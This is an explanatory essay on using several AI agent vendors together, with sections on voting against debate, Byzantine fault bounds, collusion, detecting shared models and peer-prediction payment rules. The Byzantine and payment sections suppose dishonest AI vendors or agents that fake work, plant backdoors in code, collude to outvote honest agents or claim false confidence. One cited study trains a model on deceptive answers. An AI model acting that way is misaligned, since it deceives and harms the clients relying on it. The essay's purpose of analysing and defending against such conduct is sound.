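| 2,000 | 42.1% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

When a small token budget is split among several copies of a model, each copy has too little room to reason. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, the single agent hardly improves, so the copies catch up. On one set of questions, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than one agent at the two highest token limits. The experiment can't show how models from rival vendors would do, because all the copies came from one model.

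Anchan and Sen describe the choice as a comparison of two limits. An agent that thinks for longer eventually stops improving, at an error rate they call ε∞. Parallel attempts stop improving when only shared failures remain, which in the simplest example is at an error rate of ρ × ε, where ε is the error rate of each attempt and ρ is the correlation between failures. With a large enough budget, parallel attempts win if

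ρ × ε < ε∞

If each attempt fails 20% of the time and the correlation between failures is 0.5, adding parallel attempts can't reduce the error rate below 10%. If longer thinking can't get one agent's error rate below 12%, the client should eventually prefer more attempts, but if longer thinking can reach 8%, one agent is better. Using agents from different vendors may lower the correlation. These results come from a simplified model, and a client would have to measure the failure rate, the correlation and the limit of longer thinking on its own tasks.

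### Debating agents compared with a plain vote

Many reported gains from using several agents come from agents that talk to one another or divide the work. These results don't measure the value of independent voting, and comparisons that account for budget often favour voting.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, November 2026) re-examined the tables of nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations. Many researchers had compared a group of agents with a single pass by one model, although the group used far more computation. *PACE* also compared the groups with baselines that pooled several independent samples from one model or matched the groups' budget.

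In comparisons that included both a single pass and a sampled baseline, the group beat the single pass 123 times, but in 53 of those its lead disappeared once the single model could pool several samples. Against sampled or matched baselines, groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate and failed to beat them in 74% of comparisons. Repeated sampling alone raised a single model's accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. In data from one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a vote of five runs 74.7%, and a debate that began with those same five answers 71.5%.

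The nine studies aren't a random sample of the literature. Six set out to check claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Their controls also differed a good deal. Only two studies enforced a shared limit, Tran and Kiela's on thinking tokens and Yubin Kim and colleagues' on steps. In those two, the groups trailed by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 5.1 points against baselines that pooled samples without a matched budget. Jwalapuram and colleagues recorded costs without equalising them. According to Anchan and Sen's summary of that study, a vote on repeated samples beat six automated multi-agent systems almost everywhere, often at under a tenth of the cost. Wunderlich and colleagues compared systems at roughly similar levels of computation, and theirs was the only one of the nine studies in which the groups scored higher, by two points.

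Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit appears to leave out one of the designs Tran and Kiela tested, independent copies with a judge. His figures for their study match the averages for the other two designs, a debate and a chain of agents that work in sequence. The independent copies did worse than a single agent at every budget, by about four points on average. His average shortfall of 0.7 points for the study also includes results at the 100-token limit, where a single agent hardly reasons and agents that communicate do much better.

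Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran his own test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. To make the comparison fair, he worked out how many independent samples use as many tokens as a debate. For K agents that debate for T rounds, with each agent reading the others' latest messages, the number is

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

where r is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Five agents and three rounds equal 15 + 40r samples, or 23 if r is 0.2. The debate in his test used as many tokens as about 22 samples.

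The five-agent debate was right on 56.7% of the questions, while a vote of 16 samples was right on 58.1% and used 29% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. The methods differed more clearly in how often the agents agreed on a wrong answer. All five debaters finished with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A client that uses disagreement as a warning would lose most of those warnings by letting the agents talk first.

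*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) tests more kinds of coordination but controls fewer variables. It compares one GPT-4.1 agent with six systems in which GPT-4.1 agents debate, take roles or pass work to one another. Each system ran three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, with the same tools and the same step limit per agent, but without an equal budget.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens compared with one agent |
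|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 times |
| One agent | 76.7% | 1 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 times |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 times |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 times |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 times |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 times |

Only EvoAgent, which repeatedly rewrites its agents' instructions, beat the single agent in all three runs. It used about 207,000 tokens for each extra correct answer, while the single agent averaged about 31,000 per correct answer. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens and was less accurate overall, although it did 22 points better on following instructions. In one run on school math problems, Fu and colleagues compared the first and final answers for 371 tasks. Discussion changed 36 answers from right to wrong and only six from wrong to right.

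Dividing the work sometimes helped. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching and reading files, Jarvis solved 46.7%, compared with 37.6% for one agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. Fu and colleagues ran that test only once. None of their six systems simply takes a vote among agents working alone, so the study is evidence about coordination, not about redundant delegation.

### Where pools of smaller models won

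Voting has beaten the best single model in some pools of modest models, though often by little. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), a vote of three small open models was right on 78.9% of medical questions, compared with 77.7% for the best of the three alone. At three times the price, the vote would save money if an error cost more than about 167 times as much as one model's answer.

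Some groups of models work better because the models fail in different ways. In one task from *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three models extracted hazard codes for chemicals, and a majority vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which a single model failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes returned no codes at all, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B sometimes left one out, and they never failed on the same run. The one uncorrected failure occurred when Gemini's service was unavailable, leaving only two models to vote. The test covered only seven substances, so the lack of overlap between the two models' failures could easily be luck.

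Cheap models can also replace an expensive one. Liu and colleagues' cascade matched or beat GPT-6 Sol on three of the five kinds of error at 1.2% to 3.3% of its cost. It trailed by 3.9 points on self-contradictions and 7.1 points on broken instructions. Most of the saving came from the low price of the decision models.

Skurikhin and colleagues reported the largest gain on IFEval, a set of 541 requests with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. Their best group used two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It met every rule in 97.3% of requests, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.4, the strongest single model, and cost less per request. The group used the benchmark's own checker, not a vote, to pick out drafts that met the rules. If none did, a judging model explained the violations and the small models tried again, up to twice. The large models had no such help,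 and GPT-5.4 might have closed the gap with the checker and three attempts. A client whose requirements a program can check may therefore get good value from cheap agents and repeated attempts, without needing the agents to agree.

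## How many dishonest or faulty vendors can a vote withstand?

Votes among vendors have so far only had to cope with honest mistakes, but a vendor may also cheat. It could return a quick guess instead of doing the work, steer a research report towards its own products, or hide a backdoor to the client's systems in a program. Engineers call the worst case a Byzantine fault, in which a participant may do anything, including telling different parties different things.

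If the client collects every answer itself, 2f + 1 agents are enough to withstand f dishonest or faulty ones, provided that the others all give the same answer. If the agents have to reach agreement among themselves, they may need 3f + 1.

### The Byzantine generals

The larger number comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In its scenario, generals camped around an enemy city must agree on one plan, but they can communicate only by messenger and some of them are traitors. The hard part is getting one general's message reliably to all the others. When a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, all the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

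If one of three generals is a traitor, they can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they act alike. Suppose Lieutenant 1 is ordered to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was told to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

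Larger groups face the same limit. If six generals could cope with two traitors, then three generals could cope with one by each playing the part of two of the six, which is impossible. In general, coping with f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he now has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the true order at least twice and follows it. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

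The limit exists because a general can misreport what another general said. If every order carries a signature that nobody can forge, Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order to retreat. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can detect it by comparing them and fall back on a plan agreed in advance. Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages solve the problem with any number of traitors. But if the generals then vote on what each of them recommends, the loyal ones still need to outnumber the traitors, because a signature proves who cast a vote, not that the vote is honest.

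### When the client counts the votes

A client of several vendors is usually in an easier position than a general in the Byzantine generals problem, because each vendor sends its answer directly to the client and the vendors don't need to agree with one another. A dishonest vendor can still lie to the client, but it can't give different answers to different voters, since only the client counts the answers.

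*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) gives the number of copies needed to tolerate f faulty ones. If faulty copies may return anything, a majority vote needs 2f + 1 copies, so that the f + 1 good ones outvote the rest. If faulty copies can only stop, and others can detect that they have, f + 1 copies are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct.

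Detecting a false answer also takes only f + 1 agents. At least one of them is honest, so f dishonest vendors can't produce a unanimous wrong answer as long as the honest agent is right. But a single dishonest vendor can force a human review of every task by always disagreeing. After each review, the client should record which vendor was wrong, and drop any vendor that keeps causing false alarms.

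| What the client needs | Agents for f faults | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an answer when some vendors visibly fail | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Notice a false answer | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Outvote false answers | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Have the agents agree among themselves, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

To withstand f dishonest vendors and another s that return nothing, the client needs 2f + s + 1 agents. It can accept an answer as soon as f + 1 agents have given it, because at least one of them must be honest. With one possible liar and one possible outage, the client hires four agents and accepts the first answer that two of them share.

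The honest agents also need the same input. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor can send different values to different processors, and that two processors may read different times from a working clock if they read it while it is changing. Similarly, agents that look up an exchange rate a minute apart can get different rates, and a dishonest website could show each agent a different page. The client can avoid this by fetching the data once and sending every agent the same copy. If that copy is wrong, all the agents will be wrong, so important data should come from more than one source.

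The client loses its advantage if it lets someone it can't trust count the votes. A vendor that also runs the aggregator can announce any result it likes, so the client should at least receive the original artifacts directly from each vendor.

The 3f + 1 bound applies when no single party counts the votes. Suppose a buyer, a seller and a carrier each use their own agent to settle a delivery date, and each keeps its own record and rejects the others' counts. If the messages are unsigned, one dishonest firm can leave the other two with different dates. Adding a fourth participant or signing the messages would prevent this.

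### Honest agents that give different answers

All these bounds assume that honest members give identical answers. Copies of an ordinary program do this when given the same input, but AI agents often don't.

Suppose a client hires five agents so that the vote can withstand two dishonest ones. The three honest agents are each right 80% of the time, independently, and their wrong answers never match anyone else's. The other two collude and always give the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins only if all three honest agents find it.

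| Honest agents that are right | Probability | Result of a plurality vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 51.2% | The right answer wins, 3 to 2 |
| Two | 38.4% | Tie, 2 to 2 |
| One or none | 10.4% | The colluders win |

A client that breaks ties at random is right 70.4% of the time, less often than a single honest agent would be. If the client instead accepts only an answer that three agents share, it never accepts the colluders' answer, but it gets the right answer 51.2% of the time and no answer otherwise. Against the same two colluders, the right answer wins outright 81.9% of the time with four honest agents and 94.2% with five.

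In a large panel, the colluders win when their votes outnumber the right ones. If honest agents are right with probability p and their errors are scattered, the right answer wins as long as the share of colluders is below

p / (1 + p)

If there are only two possible answers, every honest mistake adds a vote to the colluders' side, and the limit falls to

1 − 1/(2p)

| Accuracy of honest agents | Limit with scattered errors | Limit with two possible answers |
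|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 44% |
| 80% | 44% | 38% |
| 60% | 38% | 17% |

The textbook figure of just under one half therefore holds only for agents that are never wrong by accident.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, test a system in which some models write answers, others score them, and a rule designed to resist extreme scores picks the best answer. On one multiple-choice question, they put eight honest scorers against a growing number of colluders, who gave full marks to a planted answer and zero to every other. The system chose a right answer against up to six colluders but chose the planted one against seven, although honest scorers were still the majority. The honest scorers' marks for the best answer ranged from 66 to 100, while the colluders' marks were identical. The planted answer was also easy to recognise,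 because Jo and Park made false answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers.

A dishonest vendor may be able to swing a vote without a partner. Suppose honest agents make one popular mistake 20% of the time, such as treating 1900 as a leap year. With three honest agents, that mistake wins 10.4% of votes. If one of the three gives the wrong answer on purpose, it wins whenever at least one of the others makes the same mistake, which happens 36% of the time.

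### Counting models and owners

Schneider assumes that each failure affects at most one copy. Vendors often break that assumption, because several storefronts may sell the same model and one company may own several storefronts. The client should therefore count causes of failure instead of brand names. Here is an invented panel of five.

| Vendor | Underlying model | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | First company |
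| B | X | Second company |
| C | X | Third company |
| D | Y | Third company |
| E | Z | Fourth company |

This panel can't withstand even one fault, though five agents should withstand two. If model X makes a mistake that A, B and C all repeat, three of the five votes are wrong. A dishonest third company would control two votes, so one mistake by an honest agent could decide the result. The client would do better to hire only A, D and E, which have different models and different owners. That panel withstands any single bad model or dishonest owner, and the client pays two fewer fees.

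To build such a panel, the client has to find out which model each vendor uses and who owns the vendor. The most direct way is to require each vendor by contract to disclose both and to announce any change. A vendor's list of subcontractors that handle client data may also show which company supplies its model. In products such as GitHub's Agent HQ, the customer chooses the model and so already knows which one is used.

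If a vendor won't say which model it uses, the client can test for a shared model by sending two vendors the same questions with known answers and comparing their answers to the ones both get wrong. Almost identical errors, like those of one pair that Elliot Kim and colleagues found, would suggest a shared model. When two unrelated models both get a question wrong, they typically give the same answer 60% of the time, so they would match on ten such questions in a row only 0.6% of the time. For more accurate models, the estimated rate is 74%, which raises the chance of ten matches to 4.9%, so the client would need about 20 questions that both miss. If both agents miss the same fifth of the questions, that takes a test of about 100.

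This test can miss that vendors share a model, because different instructions, tools and random choices can make the same model give different answers. To see how much that matters, the client can ask one vendor the same questions twice and check how often it repeats its mistakes. The result also stops being valid once a vendor changes models.

Test questions cannot reveal a secret agreement between vendors that use different models, because the vendors can answer them honestly and lie only on a task worth cheating on. The client can make collusion harder by not telling vendors who else has the task and by choosing the panel at random for each task. If two of ten vendors collude and the client picks three, both are on the panel only 6.7% of the time. If the client pays vendors for agreeing, they may also collude to earn that money.

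### Can a group withstand six bad agents out of seven?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents stayed reliable when six of seven members were faulty, far above the classical limit of one third. The agents exchanged answers and confidence ratings, and each adopted the answer of a more confident neighbour. The group then chose the answer with the highest average confidence.

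The faulty agents in this experiment ran a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, than the one "honest" agent, which ran GPT-4o mini. They weren't trying to deceive anyone. The researchers tested the agents on ten school maths problems and ten safety questions, which they chose because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly. In one maths test where every agent could see all the others, the seven agents were right 70% of the time before they exchanged anything. Even if the strong agent was always right, the six supposedly malicious ones must have been right 65% of the time. If they erred independently, a plain majority vote would have been right about 88% of the time, close to the 90% that the group achieved.

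The other version of the method is a more serious challenge to the bound. Only one agent in seven began with the right answer, yet the group chose that answer on every question. It succeeded because a small classifier read each model's internal activity and predicted whether its answer was correct. With a good test of correctness, a single right agent is enough. The generals have no such test, because a lieutenant can't work out for himself what the commander ordered, whereas an agent can solve a school maths problem again. The result shows the value of checking answers but doesn't overturn the bound. A client of opaque agents couldn't use this version, because it can't see the models' internal activity and a dishonest vendor could falsify whatever it sent.

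*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun et al., 2026) tested the version that relies on reported confidence, using adversaries that gave weak models' answers and claimed to be fully confident. In one experiment, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents that had each solved every problem in a competition mathematics set faced three adversaries. After the exchange, the majority answer of the four honest agents was right on only 10% of the problems. A client that counted the seven original answers would have found a correct majority of at least four to three on every problem.

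Lee, Yun and colleagues propose a better method, in which each agent scores the others' answers itself, ignores up to three that score worse than its own, and revises its answer. The honest majority was then right on 93% of the problems. But six rounds among seven agents take 91 model calls, while a plain vote takes seven and would have done slightly better. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on the agents' ability to judge answers, and they tested only one kind of adversary. Scoring would not help on a question such as how a company's contracts round ties, because none of the agents can work that out.

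### When agents negotiate

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) studied agents without a trusted client. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. The game stopped when two thirds of the agents voted to end it.

Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Merely warning the larger model that some members might be malicious cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Success also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

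Adding even one malicious agent to eight honest ones made agreement collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad number. This happened even though the malicious agent couldn't send different messages to different members, the ability that makes the generals' problem hard.

One bad member in nine is well within the classical limit, so the result doesn't disprove the limit but shows that these models were poor at carrying out an agreement procedure. An ordinary program would have picked the median of the nine numbers in one round, although that median might not have been one of the honest agents' numbers. The study used two small models from one family and one instruction for the malicious agents, so stronger agents might do better. But a client that counts the votes itself doesn't need its agents to negotiate.

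### Treating wrong answers as crashes

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system built by their company, Lyzr, that splits work into small steps, gives each step to several models and votes on the results. They report that voting among agents with a 5% error rate reduced errors to 3.4 per million steps, a standard borrowed from manufacturing. They use 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1 to tolerate f faulty ones. This treats wrong answers as crashes, which they argue is justified because models don't deliberately try to defeat a vote.

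A system with one trusted vote counter needs only 2f + 1 agents to withstand f faulty ones, even if the faulty agents lie. Comparing them to crashed computers is unnecessary and gives the wrong reason for this number, since a crashed computer sends no vote while a wrong agent votes for a wrong answer. The comparison also hides the main danger, which is that honest agents may make the same mistake. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that wrong answers seldom match.

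Under that assumption, 13 agents would produce about one error per million steps. But the paper also gives a formula for correlated errors. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, p is one agent's error rate and P is the error rate of an independent vote, the vote's error rate is at most

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at about 0.08. With p at 5%, the formula then gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the figure they report. They also say a vote of 11 such agents could meet the standard with a correlation as high as 0.99, but this seems to be an algebra mistake. When the formula is solved correctly, 11 agents would miss the standard even with no correlation, and 13 would meet it only with a correlation of about 0.00005 or less.

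The system also doesn't always use 13 agents, because it starts with five and adds more only if the vote is contested. By the same formula for independent errors, at least four of the first five agents would be wrong in about 30 of every million steps. If their wrong answers matched, the system would accept the result without adding more agents.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share. In their tests, it failed on steps that were ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the agents had.

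## Can vendors be paid by how well their answers agree?

A client can tie vendors' pay to how well their answers agree, and some payment rules make honest effort more profitable than guessing. These rules work only if vendors have no easier way to agree than doing the work, and two vendors that run the same model may give the same answer without any effort.

A vendor can save money by running a cheaper model or stopping early, and a client that sees only the finished work may not notice. Companies that hire people to label images online have the same problem, as do teachers whose students mark one another's essays. One approach is peer prediction, which means paying people based on how their reports compare with other people's, without a known right answer to check against.

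### Paying for a match

The simplest rule is output agreement, under which the client pays a vendor whenever its answer matches another vendor's. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the ESP game, an online game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same label for it.

Suppose two vendors label invoices "good" or "bad", and 90% of the invoices are good. If both vendors make an effort, each judges 90% of the invoices correctly, and their errors are independent. Their answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If both always answer "good" without checking, their answers match 100% of the time.

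The rule fails even if one of the vendors is honest. An honest vendor answers "good" for 82% of the invoices, so a lazy partner that always answers "good" matches it 82% of the time, exactly as often as a hard-working partner would. If 95% of the invoices were good, a vendor that spotted a fault would expect its honest partner to report one only 36% of the time, so it would earn more by answering "good". The client would then stop hearing about the faults the check is meant to find.

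One solution is to pay more for matches on rare answers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a rule by Boi Faltings and colleagues that divides the payment for a match by how often vendors give that answer. If the vendors in the example are honest, a match on "good" earns 1/0.82 = 1.22 and a match on "bad" earns 1/0.18 = 5.56. Honest vendors average 1.39 per invoice, while vendors that always answer "good" earn 1.

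### Scoring a report as a prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu, it was the first method to make honesty a strict equilibrium without verifying the answers. In such an equilibrium, each vendor does better by being honest than by doing anything else, as long as the others are honest.

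Instead of rewarding a match, the client treats each vendor's report as a forecast of what the other vendor will report. It then grades the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives forecasters the highest average score when they state what they really believe. One such rule is

score = 1 − (1 − q)²

where q is the probability that the forecast gave to the answer that the other vendor actually returned.

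In the example, a vendor that sees a good invoice should expect an honest partner to answer "good" 89% of the time. A vendor that sees a fault should expect the partner to answer "good" or "bad" equally often, because faults are rare and the vendor may be mistaken. The client therefore treats a report of "good" as an 89% forecast that the partner will also answer "good", which scores 0.99 if the partner does and 0.21 if not. A report of "bad" becomes a 50% forecast, which scores 0.75 either way. A vendor that has seen a fault earns 0.75 by reporting it and 0.60 on average by hiding it. Over all invoices, an honest vendor averages 0.875, compared with 0.847 for one that always answers "good" without looking.

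But if both vendors always answer "good", each earns 0.99. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that giving the same answer every time is also an equilibrium of such rules and can pay better than telling the truth. To calculate the forecasts, the client also has to know in advance how common faults are and how accurate the vendors are. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes getting around this by asking the participants for the missing probabilities or by giving them several tasks.

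Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, takes the first approach. Each participant gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the participants predicted earn more. The score for an answer is

log(actual share / typical predicted share)

where the typical prediction is a geometric mean. Suppose 100 vendors check one faulty invoice and 90 of them find the fault. Those 90 each expect half of the others to answer "bad", while the other ten expect only 11% to do so, which gives a typical prediction of 43%. The actual share is 90%, so answering "bad" scores log(0.90/0.43) = 0.74, while answering "good" scores −1.67. Participants also earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

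This method rewards an unpopular opinion as long as it is less unpopular than people expected, which suits surveys. It doesn't suit a client with three vendors because, as Gao and colleagues note, honesty is guaranteed to be an equilibrium only when there are infinitely many participants. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later devised a version for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh observe that its participants can earn the maximum reward by all giving the same answer every time.

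### Subtracting the agreement that costs nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh take the second approach, with a rule for vendors that each do several tasks of the same kind. Suppose both vendors check invoice A, the first also checks invoice B, and the second also checks invoice C. The client pays for a match on A but deducts the same amount if the first vendor's answer on B matches the second vendor's answer on C. On average, a vendor earns

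stake × (agreement on the same task − agreement across different tasks)

where the stake is the amount the client pays for one match.

Each vendor earns the stake times the rate at which vendors agree on the same invoice minus the rate at which they agree on different invoices. Vendors that always answer "good" agree every time in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Vendors that toss coins also earn 0 on average, because they agree equally often in both cases. Honest vendors agree on the same invoice 82% of the time. Each also gives its more common answer 82% of the time, so they agree on different invoices 0.82² + 0.18² = 70.5% of the time. Each therefore earns about 0.115 times the stake, and honest effort is profitable only if it costs less than that.

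If the two vendors' accuracies are p and q, and a share g of the work is good, the average earnings are

stake × 2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) × g × (1 − g)

The simplified formula in Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof omits a factor of 2, although the line before it gives the right value. The formula shows that a vendor earns more as its own accuracy rises if its partner is honest and does better than chance. It also shows when this incentive is weak.

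| Share of work that is good | Accuracy of both vendors | Earnings as a share of the stake | Stake needed per euro of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.320 | €3.10 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.115 | €8.70 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.029 | €34.70 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.013 | €78.90 |

The stakes are highest when faults are rare, which is also when a vendor is most tempted to skip the check.

If checking an invoice costs a vendor 5 euros, the stake has to be at least 43.40 euros. An honest vendor then averages 5 euros per invoice, receiving 43.40 euros on 24% of invoices, owing that amount on 13% and getting nothing on the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one full stake to every payment so that nobody ever owes money. An honest vendor would then earn about 48 euros for 5 euros' worth of effort, and a lazy one would earn 43 euros for no effort. It would be much cheaper to keep a running balance and settle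 it after many invoices. After 100 invoices, each with its own comparison tasks, an honest vendor's balance would be negative only about 2% of the time.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort by everyone is the equilibrium with the highest payoff, but it isn't the only equilibrium. If a vendor's partner always answers "good", the vendor earns 0 on average however hard it works, so it has no reason to work. They also prove that honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is some chance, however small, that a trusted agent does each task. But when everyone else is lazy, a vendor gains from working only if its partner turns out to be the trusted agent. If that happens on one task in ten, the stake must be ten times as high to give the same incentive.

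The tasks must also be alike, and the vendors mustn't know which tasks they share or which the client will use for the deduction. Shnayder and colleagues show that two agents and three tasks are enough, and *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a version that needs only two tasks. The method therefore suits a stream of invoices but not a single program.

### When there are more than two answers

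When a check has graded answers, as many do, vendors can earn more by blurring the grades. Suppose two vendors classify invoices as having no fault, a minor fault or a serious fault. The table shows how often each pair of honest judgements occurs.

| | Second vendor: none | Second vendor: minor | Second vendor: serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vendor: none | 50% | 6% | 4% |
| First vendor: minor | 6% | 10% | 8% |
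| First vendor: serious | 4% | 8% | 4% |

Honest vendors match 64% of the time on the same invoice and 44.3% of the time on different invoices, so each earns the difference, 0.197 times the stake. If both call every serious fault minor, they match 80% of the time on the same invoice and 52% on different ones, and each earns 0.28 times the stake. They therefore earn more by hiding the difference between minor and serious faults.

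Shnayder and colleagues prove that the simple rule is safe if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely from the partner. They checked this condition on 325,523 marks that students in 17 online courses gave one another's work on 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. It fails because neighbouring grades go together, so if one student gives an essay 2 out of 5, another is more likely to give it 3.

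Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, also pays for answers that differ but tend to occur together. For each pair of answers i and j, the client needs to know whether

Δᵢⱼ = P(i and j on the same task) − P(i) × P(j)

is positive or negative. If it is positive, the client treats the pair as a match. In the example, one vendor reports "minor" and the other "serious" on 8% of invoices in each direction, compared with the 3.8% expected by chance, so the client counts this pair as a match. Honest vendors then earn 0.28, and they gain nothing by calling serious faults minor.

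They lose nothing by it either. Shnayder and colleagues' method guarantees what they call informed truthfulness, which means that no strategy earns more than honesty and that vendors who ignore the work earn strictly less. But *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* explains that honesty is strictly better than every alternative only if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. "Minor" and "serious" have the same pattern here, so a client that needs to hear about serious faults can't rely on this payment to reveal them.

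The client needs only the signs, not the exact probabilities. With many tasks, it can estimate the signs from the vendors' reports, though the guarantee is then slightly weaker.

### Paying for written reports

Two research reports never match word for word, but a language model can measure how much one helps to predict the other. Schoenebeck and Yu designed a payment rule with three roles. A source and a target each report, and an expert predicts the target's report, first without the source's report and then with it. The source earns

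log P(target's report | source's report) − log P(target's report)

Suppose the expert is a language model that gives a sentence in the second report a probability of one in 1,000 on its own and one in 50 given the first report. The first report made the sentence 20 times as likely, so that report earns log 20, or about 3.0. The rule is based on the idea that someone who solves a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who gets it wrong can't predict a better answer.

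Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt this rule to evaluate and train language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Every model takes a turn as source and as target, and one or more separate models serve as the experts. The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and scored the responses without using the correct answers.

In the training test, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged answers directly worked less well.

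The result shows that the scores can steer a model towards the truth when four copies of one model answer and only one of them is told to deceive. Payment affects a vendor's answers less directly, because the money goes to a company, which then decides whether to spend more on the task.

The scores were also much less reliable as a measure of correctness. Qiu and colleagues measured how well they correlated with correctness for experts of different sizes, with answers from models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Here is how the peer prediction scores compared with the verdicts of a model of the same size that judged each answer directly.

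| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that a small expert relies more on the source's report because it can't work out the answer itself, so a deceptive report does more damage to its prediction and earns a lower score. A client would have to test several experts on tasks with known answers before using the scores to set pay.

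The correlation between average score and average accuracy across groups of questions also varied by subject, from 0.80 for mathematics to 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues also compared an honest copy of a model with a deceptive one. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models, so a vendor's pay would have to depend on many tasks.

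Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler test that needs no token probabilities. They show a model two pieces of writing and ask whether both come from the same source, such as the same article. The score is

share of same-source pairs that the model recognises − share of different-source pairs that it wrongly accepts

This has the same form as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but uses a model to classify which pairs match. If the model correctly classifies 90% of the same-source pairs as matches and wrongly classifies 30% of the others as matches, the score is 0.6. The score estimates mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. An agent that only garbles or cuts its information can't raise the mutual information between its report and another agent's.

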